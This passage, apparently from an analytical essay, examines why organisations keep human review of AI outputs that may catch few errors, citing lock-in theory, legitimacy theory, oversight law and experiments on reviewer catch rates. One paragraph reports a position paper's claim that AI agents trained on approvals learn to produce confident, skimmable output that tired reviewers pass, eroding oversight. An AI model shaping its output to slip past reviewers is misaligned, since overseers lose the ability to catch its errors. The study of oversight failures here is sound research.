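This assumes the switch would be worth making if the audit stayed useful. An outsider observing the agency during the first year would see it keep an inferior method despite having a profitable replacement available, and might wrongly conclude that it was locked in.

The calculation can easily favour switching instead. If the audit would also save claimants £100,000 in losses in the first year, and the agency counted those losses, g would rise to £200,000 and the agency should switch at once. It should also switch at once if a simpler audit cost £150,000, because the expected waste would then be only £75,000.

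Waiting is useful only if the agency will know more at the end of the year. If the next year looks just as uncertain, the agency could repeat the same argument indefinitely and lose £100,000 each time. Constant change is a better argument for adopting cheap, reversible methods than for keeping the old review. A trial in one department, for instance, would provide information sooner than waiting.

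David uses option value mainly to warn against committing too early. The harder a decision is to reverse, the more valuable it is to gather information first, whether the decision is to adopt a review or to abandon one. A legislature that writes individual approval into law before anyone has measured how well it works also gives up options.

### When nobody measures the catch rate

The efficiency view is weakest when nobody has tested the review. A third-degree failure requires somebody to know that a better option exists. If an organisation never measures its catch rate, nobody may know that the review is failing, so the organisation seems to avoid the charge of inefficiency simply because it didn't check.

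Liebowitz and Margolis are not entirely consistent about this. They require for the third degree that someone "has, or could obtain" the necessary information, which would cover a catch rate that an office could easily measure. But a footnote assigns to the second degree cases where people could have learned more by spending resources. Their example is the electric car, which might have become better than the petrol car if manufacturers had spent the twentieth century developing batteries. An office can start measuring its catch rate next week by planting 100 errors in its queue, whereas nobody can now test what a century of battery development would have produced.

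One way to repair the test is to apply it to the decision not to measure whether the review works. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 30% chance that the review is nominal, and that replacing it in that case would gain £200,000 after all costs. If an accurate measurement costs £10,000, measuring is worth, on average, 30% of £200,000 minus £10,000, or £50,000. The manager can know this without knowing whether the review works, so refusing to measure is itself a remediable failure.

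It is harder to settle who bears the burden of proof. Liebowitz and Margolis place it on the critic, who must identify a feasible improvement in the particular case. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey similarly asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not switched keyboards if a better one existed. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, calls this reasoning circular, because it assumes that somebody would already have corrected any serious failure. He also asks why people who believe the losses are small shouldn't have to prove it.

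His objection is particularly strong for human review. An outside critic usually can't plant errors in an organisation's queue to measure the reviewers' catch rate, and without that rate can't show that an alternative would do better. The organisation can run this test, so if it says that keeping the review is the efficient choice, it is reasonable to ask for the catch rate and treat the claim as unproven until it has one.

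## The legitimacy view: that review is kept for law, appearance and blame

If an organisation keeps review mainly for law, appearance and blame, as the legitimacy view holds, it may have a reason not to measure its catch rate, because a low figure can only cause trouble.

### Structures that outsiders expect

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt formal departments and procedures partly because society regards them as proper. They wanted to explain why organisations have so many of these structures, which were usually thought to coordinate work, when research kept finding that daily work didn't follow them. An organisation with the expected structure gains legitimacy, meaning outsiders assume it is acting responsibly and go on supporting it, whether or not the structure works.

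For example, a company puts up No Smoking signs, even if nobody enforces them, partly because a missing sign invites a charge of negligence. Managers commission economic analyses that perhaps nobody reads, and can then show that they acted prudently if their plan fails. Similarly, a person who approves every AI output could protect an organisation from a charge of negligence and help it show that it acted prudently.

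The expected structure may get in the way of the work. If a benefits office read every file for ten minutes, its queue might stop moving. It could drop the review and claim to be more efficient, but it might struggle to prove that. It could admit that the review doesn't suit the work, or promise to reform it, but either way it would be telling everyone that the present arrangement is inadequate. Meyer and Rowan think organisations usually do something easier, which is to keep the formal structure and let the actual work differ from it. They call this decoupling.

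Decoupling lasts only while nobody looks closely, so Meyer and Rowan expect decoupled organisations to avoid inspection and play down data on results, as when hospitals ignore their cure rates. They also expect outsiders such as boards and accrediting agencies to cooperate, because it is simpler for them to accept credentials at face value.

This changes the earlier calculation about whether to measure a review. A £10,000 test was worth £50,000 on average to a manager who saw a 30% chance that the review was nominal. If the result would become public, and a bad one would cost the organisation £300,000 in lawsuits and lost trust, testing adds an expected loss of £90,000. The manager is then £40,000 better off, on average, without the test. The people whose cases the office decides would still be better off if it ran the test.

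None of this requires fraud. Meyer and Rowan stress that people in decoupled organisations mostly act in good faith and often make things work informally, and they take no position on whether such organisations do worse overall. Their paper is theoretical, and its main examples are schools and hospitals. They expect decoupling mostly where outsiders find results hard to judge, so the analogy probably fits the review of domestic violence predictions better than the review of payments, where somebody will soon notice three extra zeros.

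### Forty-one policies

Governments have often made human review a condition of using algorithms. Green (2021) collected 41 documents that require or recommend it in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. These are 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial American tools that score criminal defendants or families reported to child welfare services. Green sorted the documents by their central principle.

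| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | A Canadian directive under which a person must make the final decision in high-impact cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A Washington State law on facial recognition |

Green then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably do what any of the three approaches requires. He also concluded that officials and the public accept algorithms they would otherwise question because a person is formally in charge.

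His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that the scores could be wrong or biased, but allowed judges to consider them in sentencing as long as the judges kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. The court accepted the tool because a judge would make the final decision, although it had little evidence that judges correct bad scores.

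An agency can also describe the same tool in two ways. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise. When critics objected, it called the algorithm a "second opinion" that staff would review.

Green's counts don't represent policy in general, since he found the documents by searching and about a quarter of them concern a few disputed tools. A larger problem is that he shows human review makes algorithms easier to accept, which doesn't establish why legislators required it. They may sincerely have believed that reviewers would catch errors. To show that agencies keep nominal review for the sake of acceptance, researchers would have to find out whether agencies drop it when it no longer makes algorithms easier to accept.

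Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they appoint anyone to oversee it. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show by experiment, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had to approve surveillance technology since 2018. Without good evidence, the agency couldn't use the algorithm, even if it added a reviewer. By Meyer and Rowan's argument, though, the written justification could become a formality as easily as a reviewer's signature can.

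### The person who takes the blame

When a decision carries a reviewer's name, people also know whom to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest operator takes the blame for events they barely controlled, which protects the technology rather than the person.

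In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots' loss of control. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. A failure in the handover therefore counts as the pilot's failure.

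A similar thing happened in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The driver had apparently been looking down, so she had made a mistake too. Elish claims that attention shifts to the operator's mistake and away from the designers and managers who set up the conditions for it.

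The pattern has exceptions. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and its software and manufacturer were blamed. The operators could not have known about the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Elish infers that operators are most likely to be blamed right after a highly publicised accident. Wrongly refused benefit claims rarely get that much attention, but if one did, the approval log would contain the name of a person who could have stopped the refusal.

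Kasneci and Kasneci describe a mismatch in which judgement passes from people to systems but accountability does not pass with it to the same degree. Green gives a case from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

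These cases show that a human in the loop can end up shielding others from blame, but not that anyone put the person there for that purpose. Elish says it can happen by accident. She writes about public perceptions of blame and leaves legal liability aside. Employers often have to pay for their employees' mistakes, so a named reviewer may protect a manager's reputation better than the organisation's budget.

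### What the law asks for

An organisation might keep a nominal review because the law requires a person to be involved. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Read literally, the article does not apply if anyone takes part in the decision. Green argues that this encourages organisations to add a nominal review.

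Europe's data protection authorities responded with guidance that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". Under this guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant information. Green reports that this guidance and the ICO's also treat very frequent agreement with the algorithm as a warning sign. Office B in the earlier example overrode only 0.5% of outputs and caught every error, so frequent agreement is an understandable warning sign but not proof of poor review. A reviewer who knows that someone is counting overrides could also override a few outputs for appearance's sake.

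The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the stricter test into statute by treating a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. It also lets organisations automate many more decisions, provided they tell people and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. British companies therefore have less legal reason to have a token reviewer check every decision. If they keep such reviewers where the Act no longer gives them a reason to, data protection law probably doesn't explain why the practice persists.

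Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes furthest towards effective review. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

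These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as many in employment and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The EU cited late technical standards and slow national preparations as reasons for the changes. It also softened a separate duty, so organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support their learning.

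Most high-risk systems already in use before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could discourage reform, because a company that improved its review screen would bring the whole system under the Act if regulators counted the new screen as a significant change. It is not yet clear whether they will.

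South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires businesses that offer high-impact AI to provide for human management and supervision, adopt a risk management plan, and keep records of their safety measures.

| Law | Where a person must be present | Where the review must be effective |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision with no human involvement falls under the restriction | Official guidance excludes token involvement |
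| UK Act of 2025 | A person must be available if someone contests an automated decision | Only meaningful involvement takes a decision out of the automated category |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Someone must oversee each high-risk system | Overseers need competence, authority and a system they can effectively oversee |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses must provide for human supervision of high-impact AI | The general duty sets no measure of effectiveness |

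None of these laws sets a minimum catch rate. Even the EU's requirements mostly concern what reviewers need to do the job. Likewise, none of the policies Green surveyed required a test of how well people and the algorithm worked together before an agency began using it.

### When visible compliance is cheaper

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) offers a mathematical model of why an organisation might meet every visible requirement and still do little to prevent harm. Its actors are a vendor that sells an AI system, a deployer that uses it, and a regulator that can punish harm only when somebody produces evidence. The model doesn't include human reviewers, so applying it to them is an inference.

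The vendor moves first, choosing how open to inspection the system will be and how much to spend on mitigation (work that makes harm less likely). The deployer buys the system only if its openness reaches a required minimum, then decides how closely to monitor it. Monitoring makes evidence of harm more likely, which helps the deployer recover some of its losses. But a deployer for which switching vendors is expensive has less leverage, recovers less, and so monitors less.

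The vendor never offers more openness than the minimum, because the extra would cost money and make penalties more likely. Its spending on mitigation depends on its chance of being caught. In the paper's worked example, the system causes harm with probability 0.6 − e, where e is the amount of mitigation, and mitigation costs e²/2. The penalty for a proven harm is 1. If the deployer doesn't monitor at all, the minimum openness of 0.2 produces evidence with probability

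p = 1 − exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.18

At level e, a little more mitigation costs the vendor e per unit and saves it 0.18 in expected penalties, so the vendor stops at 0.18. Each harm costs society 1, so it would be worth raising mitigation to 0.6, which would prevent harm completely.

Burnat and Davidson call it proxy compliance when a vendor meets the visible minimum but mitigates less than would be best for society. They compare three settings:

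| Setting | Openness | Monitoring | Mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High switching cost, no independent audit | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Low switching cost, no independent audit | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Low switching cost and strong independent audit | 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

An inspector who looked only at openness would see the same figure in all three. Lower switching costs help somewhat. Independent audits help more because they produce evidence that doesn't depend on the vendor or the deployer. In this example, a strong enough audit prevents all harm whatever the switching cost. Raising the required minimum also increases mitigation, so formal requirements still have some value in the model.

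The numbers are illustrative, and the model covers one vendor at one moment. Burnat and Davidson add that audits can become ceremonial too, because auditors and the firms they inspect may share an interest in looking rigorous.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier review platform, where replacing the 20-second check with the 10-minute one prevented a further 55% of the losses from errors but left the organisation £417,000 a year worse off. Suppose a regulator now fines the organisation for each uncaught error it can prove. To make up the £417,000, the expected fines if nobody caught any errors would have to be about £758,000 a year. If the regulator can prove only one error in twenty, it would have to set fines totalling about £15 million for errors that cost the organisation £1 million. With smaller fines, the organisation does better to keep collecting signatures through the 20-second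 check and pay the occasional fine.

In the model, the deployer's monitoring only produces evidence after the event, whereas a human reviewer who rejects a wrong output prevents the harm. Careful review can therefore be worth paying for even when an organisation cannot get compensation from its vendor.

### Where legitimacy and lock-in overlap

Meyer and Rowan write that an organisation can be "locked into isomorphism", meaning it has to match what those around it expect. Burnat and Davidson use "lock-in" for the cost of switching vendors, which they treat as a fixed number. Neither use requires increasing returns.

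A legal duty can keep a review in place even without increasing returns. Suppose the existing review is worth 2 to each of twenty offices, an alternative is worth 9, and offices gain nothing from using the same method. If the law imposes an expected fine of 10 for dropping the review, an office that switches ends up with 9 − 10 = −1. Each office therefore keeps the review, and would do so even if it were the only office in the country. Switching together wouldn't help, because all twenty would face the fine.

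Now suppose that no statute requires the review, but courts judge negligence by what similar organisations do. Each office that keeps the review adds 0.5 to the expected penalty for lacking one. With about twenty offices keeping it, the penalty is again about 10 and no office drops the review. But if all twenty dropped it together, the penalty would disappear and each would get 9. The offices behave the same way in both cases, but only the second involves increasing returns.

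Real legal systems probably contain some of both. The first organisation to write a policy on human review may pay lawyers to draft it, while the hundredth can copy a template. Auditors who have seen many approval logs can check another one quickly, but an organisation with a different method has to explain it to them. Court rulings can have a similar effect, because each ruling that accepts an argument makes it safer for the next agency to rely on it. Six years before *Loomis*, Indiana's Supreme Court had also accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges kept their discretion. Organisations may also adopt human review because they expect everyone else to, which is the adaptive expectations mechanism.

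Laws themselves spread by imitation. Green lists Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa among the countries with restrictions on solely automated decisions much like the GDPR's. A multinational company might then find it easiest to use one approval procedure everywhere. But imitation has limits. Green notes that Canada's privacy regulator stopped calling for such restrictions once their weakness became apparent.

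No study has measured how large these effects are for human review, and some must level off, since a template is hardly easier to copy the thousandth time than the hundredth. The effects could also change direction. If auditors learned to plant errors and courts began asking for catch rates, the same shared experience would make effective review cheaper to run, and organizations would take on more risk by keeping review that doesn't work.

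## First point in dispute: does the review still catch errors?

Lock-in would explain why an organisation keeps a review that no longer works. If the reviewers still stop enough wrong outputs to be worth their cost, there is no failed review to explain, and the efficiency view is probably right about that organisation. Researchers therefore need to establish the catch rate before they argue about causes.

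The early catch rate matters as well as the current one, because path dependence requires that the review once worked. Few organisations publish either rate, so the evidence comes from experiments and from what journalists, litigants and software companies have released about real review queues.

### When the AI starts to fail

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice a diagnostic AI breaking down. The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with the help of a recommendation. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited the recommendations so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the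 last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

The doctors' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong, so 58% is also the share of errors they caught (280 of 480). The review was much more than nominal, although guessing between the two possible answers would have caught about half the errors.

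The doctors' accuracy when working alone is a more informative comparison. Half of the participants classified each sound before they saw the recommendation and could then revise their answer. Their unaided accuracy stayed about the same in all four blocks. In the last block, they were less accurate after seeing the AI's answer than before, so they were changing correct classifications to wrong ones.

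Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation didn't help here, although many researchers recommend it as a protection against automation bias. In the last block, doctors who decided first caught 52% of the errors, while those who saw the recommendation at the start caught 65%. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that doctors doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, because their confidence in their own classifications dropped sooner than their trust in the AI.

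Few of the doctors realised that the system was failing. Afterwards, 6 of the 48 said it had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. A reviewer can correct individual errors without noticing a pattern. A hospital that relied on these doctors to report a broken system would therefore have heard from very few of them, even though they were correcting more than half of the system's mistakes.

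The first block shows the opposite problem. The AI was right nine times in ten, but the doctors using it were right only about eight times in ten. On average they must have rejected between one and two of the nine correct recommendations, depending on whether they caught the wrong one. A hospital could easily mistake these overrides for vigilance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* also reports that physicians frequently dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their own first impressions.

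The trial has limits. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors, though experience did not affect the results. Participants had no patient in front of them and no other test results. The AI's accuracy always fell in the same order, and Schlicker and colleagues can't be certain how much of the final drop came from the mismatched pictures. However, unaided accuracy held up on the same mismatched recordings, which suggests that the wrong recommendations caused most of the drop.

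*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience made more difference. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
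|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. These figures may slightly understate how many errors the radiologists detected, because mammogram ratings have several categories and a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion but still choose another wrong category. According to the review, the figures also don't carry over directly to practice, because the suggestions came from a simulated system.

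### Corrections that stop short

Reviewers can also intervene but leave much of an error uncorrected. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and a checklist marking each of the five answers as right or wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved an 8, so the proposed grade was too low. Others saw one with a single right answer, which deserved a 2, so the grade was too high. The researchers randomly told each teacher that either a colleague or an AI had proposed the grade, and the teacher then gave their own.

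| Proposed grade of 5 | Fair grade | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair grade, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues found that the AI label left harsh grades 0.30 points further from the fair grade, an increase of 22%. For lenient grades, they found no statistically significant difference between the labels.

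A teacher who left the proposed grade unchanged would have ended up 3 points away from the fair grade. The averages are all well below 3, so many teachers changed the grade whichever label they saw. When the grade was too harsh, they closed about 54% of the distance if they thought a colleague had proposed it and about 47% if they thought an AI had. They didn't let lenient grades stand more often when they thought an AI had proposed them, as they would have if they were accepting AI grades without review. The AI label therefore reduced how far teachers corrected harsh grades, but it didn't make them passive. The averages don't show whether most teachers moved the grade part of the way or whether some corrected it fully and others left it alone.

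This makes override rates harder to use. If a teacher raised the harsh grade from 5 to 6, a log would record an override, even though the grade would still be two points too low.

The result is worrying for insurance and benefits, where a wrongful refusal errs on the harsh side. If claims reviewers behave like these teachers, they will correct an AI's wrongful refusals less fully than a colleague's. That is an inference, and claims reviewers rarely have an answer key. The teachers had one, so lack of information can't explain why they didn't fully correct the errors. Each teacher graded only one exercise, so the experiment can't show what happens after a thousand.

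The reason for the effect is less certain than the effect itself. Goulas and colleagues mainly attribute it to how competent teachers thought the AI was, but they asked about this only after the teachers had graded. Their account is also hard to follow. They report that teachers rated the colleague's ability higher in both scenarios, but they explain the harsh result by saying that the AI label raised perceived ability. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though Goulas and colleagues advise caution in comparing these groups. Familiarity with technology doesn't seem to guarantee better checking.

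### Approval rates and review times at work

Some of the most detailed figures from deployment concern Claude Code, a tool made by the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software. It could ask the user's permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic acknowledges that most were probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't show how many dangerous commands users approved.

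Anthropic also ran a test with planted dangerous commands, which provides much clearer evidence. According to the website Hyrax, testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests.

By the standard used here, that is nominal review. The drop within a session is unusually direct evidence that people check less carefully as approvals accumulate, although people who run long sessions may differ from those who run short ones. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automatic check. The people approving commands were users of a tool, whereas an insurer or a benefits agency employs people to review, so the figures apply to those organisations only by analogy.

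The best-known figure in insurance is Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim. It comes from ProPublica's investigation *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), in which a former company doctor said, "We literally click and submit." Policyholders who sued Cigna repeat the figure in their *Second Amended Complaint* (2023), but this isn't independent confirmation, since InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* traces the lawsuits to ProPublica's report.

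Cigna called that report "misleading and inflammatory" when it asked the court to dismiss the case. In its answer to a later version of the complaint, Cigna (2025) admits using PXDX for "high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments" but denies that PXDX is an algorithm, along with most of the other allegations. Courthouse News reports that the judge let part of the case proceed, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care is needed. The ruling did not decide how careful the doctors' reviews were.

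Even if Cigna accepted the 1.2-second figure, it would be better evidence of how much effort the doctors made than of how many errors they missed. If the list of accepted procedures was accurate, most of the denials might have been correct under the policy, and a doctor who clicked through them would have missed few errors. To find out, someone would have to properly review a random sample of the denied claims.

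An override rate can be as hard to interpret when an employer discourages overrides. UnitedHealth, another large American insurer, has used an algorithm, nH Predict, to forecast how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), a critical account of the industry, reports that internal documents set a target in 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a forecast of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. Staff under that pressure might follow a forecast they knew was wrong, so a low override rate would reveal little about their judgement. The lawsuit has forced the company to hand over internal information, which may supply better evidence.

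### Do AI agents wear down their overseers?

The decline within a Claude Code session fits a broader argument that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make about AI agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer".

They argue that an agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than a person can read them, and that person is usually also trying to get their own work done. Most requests for approval are harmless, so approving becomes a habit, and the person's skill at reviewing fades from lack of practice. They add that developers may treat approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them. The agent then learns to produce whatever tired people approve quickly, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which weakens human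 review further.

This position paper reports no new experiment, and the evidence it cites supports some steps of its argument better than others. The step about habit is fairly well supported. Mitchell and colleagues cite self-reports from programmers who found the task stultifying, and a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

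The evidence on lost skill is more mixed. They cite research from several fields on people who lost skills after relying on automation, along with early evidence that people who wrote essays with AI had lower brain connectivity. But writing an essay is very different from reviewing a queue of commands, and brain connectivity doesn't measure the share of errors a reviewer catches. They describe the training loop itself only as "potential" and give no measured example of the whole cycle.

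The newer results suggest that reviewers can become inattentive or defer too much to the AI well before they lose skill. In the heart-sound trial, doctors' unaided accuracy did not decline, yet they still accepted wrong recommendations. The Claude Code testers got worse over a single session, which is too short a time to forget how to recognise a dangerous command. Neither test lasted long enough to rule out a slower loss of skill over months or years.

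Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a longer plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't show that it fails, which would require measuring the same reviewers repeatedly over a long period.

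If the argument is right, an organisation could test its review in the first month, get a good result and be wrong to rely on that result two years later. That pattern would include the early success that path dependence requires, but it wouldn't include increasing returns, because a review doesn't automatically become more attractive to keep as its checking gets worse.

### Reviewers who did catch errors

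Some reviewers do catch serious mistakes, including at Cigna. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, describe Debby Day, who worked for the company for nearly 15 years and checked files that its nurses had prepared. She found files with the wrong name, the wrong body part or the wrong disease. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed to be evaluated for epilepsy. Day corrected the file, almost certainly preventing a denial.

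People had made these errors, so the case is only an analogy for reviewing AI, but it is a useful comparison with PXDX because the company and the profession were the same. Unlike the doctors using PXDX, Day had the patient's file and took the time to read it. By her account, her managers didn't want to hear about the mistakes, put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster. Careful review at Cigna apparently depended on a doctor who was willing to miss her targets. We can't tell from her story how many errors she missed or how typical she was.

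Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command but, according to Hyrax, reject 39% of the plans the tool proposes. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve commands by reflex. That is plausible, since a plan covers a larger piece of work and the user knows what they wanted done. But people may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how often review catches errors.

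People also find errors through appeals. Potter reports that in 2023 Medicare Advantage plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care, and that patients appealed about 12% of the denials. More than 80% of those appeals succeeded, reversing roughly 300,000 decisions, or nearly 10% of all denials. Some appeals may have succeeded because of documents the first reviewer never had, and many of the denials may not have involved AI.

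A review can be very good at finding errors and still correct hardly any of them if few cases reach it. The lawsuit over nH Predict alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If so, appeals reversed fewer than two denials in every thousand.

Reviewers' attitudes to AI may also affect how many errors they catch. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a training page based on the grading experiment, summarises a study by Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter in which people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than others. The page also mentions a preprint in which a short course on AI did not reduce over-reliance, so scepticism may be hard to teach.

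In most of these cases, the successful reviewers could compare the output with something the machine had not supplied. Day had the patient's file, Claude Code's users had their own idea of what they wanted, and the most experienced radiologists had seen many mammograms. People who appeal know their own illness and have a strong reason to object. By contrast, the doctors using PXDX reportedly had no file in front of them, and someone answering a fiftieth request may no longer be comparing it with anything. An independent standard isn't always enough, since the Greek teachers had a checklist and still left about half of the error in harsh grades. The pattern is a hypothesis, because it rests on a handful of cases that differ in many ways.

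Providing those conditions can take a lot of time and effort. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026) reports the first results of a British trial in which universities and colleges used AI to help mark students' work. Keeping academics in charge of the marking proved "more complex than one might initially think", and marking this way might not save them time in the long run. A university that found this would have a reason to abandon AI marking, or to let the checking become less thorough until AI marking did save time.

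### Judging a particular workplace

The experiments are good at identifying causes. Goulas and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so apart from chance, only the label can explain the difference in how teachers corrected harsh grades. But a hospital or a benefits office can't learn its own catch rate from an experiment. Doctors on a ward can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, which should help them. They also face fatigue and interruptions, and they may see one wrong output after hundreds of correct ones, whereas the doctors in the trial eventually faced ten wrong ones in a row. The real catch rate could be higher or lower than the one in the laboratory.

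Records from real workplaces have the opposite weakness, because they describe what reviewers do but rarely how many outputs were wrong. Evidence that doctors and teachers defer to AI makes it more likely that an office's very high approval rate reflects ineffective review, but only a test of that office's own reviewers could settle the matter.

The Claude Code test comes closest to joining the two kinds of evidence, because it measured a catch rate on a real product and compared human review with an alternative that did far better. But it doesn't fit the lock-in view well. Testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands at the beginning of a session, so there is no sign that the review ever worked well. Anthropic also replaced human review with the automatic check as the default for most individual and team subscribers, although large companies still had to opt in.

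## Second point in dispute: does persistence come from increasing returns?

Even a review that has clearly stopped working may persist for reasons other than increasing returns. Sydow and colleagues ask researchers to establish path dependence by working backwards from the present in three steps.

The researcher must first show that the practice persists despite a better alternative, which the organisation is unable to adopt. The researcher must then identify at least one self-reinforcing mechanism, and finally find the event that started the process and the point at which feedback took over.

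In a benefits office, the better alternative might be a sampled audit, and the mechanism might be complementarity between the approval step and the systems built around it. The starting event might be the order for the approval software.

Evidence of increasing returns has to cover the years before a practice is locked in. In their 2020 article, Sydow and colleagues argue that self-reinforcement stops at lock-in, after which people simply keep reproducing the practice. A researcher who arrives at that stage will find a procedure that is hard to leave but isn't getting harder to leave, which is also what an ordinary switching cost would produce. Because nobody can tell in advance which procedures will become locked in, researchers usually reconstruct the process afterwards. Koch, Eisend and Petermann warn in *Complexity, Decision-Making and Cognitive Path Dependency* that someone who already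 knows the outcome can easily pick out some feature of the setting and call it the cause.

### What each explanation leads us to expect

The four explanations differ most clearly in their predictions about what happens when conditions change. These predictions are inferences from the theories, and nobody has tested them on human review.

| Explanation | The people who chose the review leave | Use of the review spreads | The law stops requiring or rewarding it | Someone shows that a better method works |
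|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Successors keep it | It becomes harder to leave, until it is locked in | It stays if its other shared benefits are large enough | Departments won't move alone but may move together |
| Sunk cost | Successors are more willing to drop it | No effect, unless more managers stake their reputations on it | Little effect, though its sponsor gains an excuse to stop | Its sponsor resists, while people with no stake in it accept the new method |
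| Efficiency | No effect | No effect, unless wider use changes the costs or benefits | Management recalculates and may drop it | Management switches if the gain exceeds the switching cost |
| Legitimacy | No effect | No effect under a fixed legal duty, but more pressure if courts judge by common practice | Management drops it or adapts it to the new rule | It stays until outsiders accept the new method |

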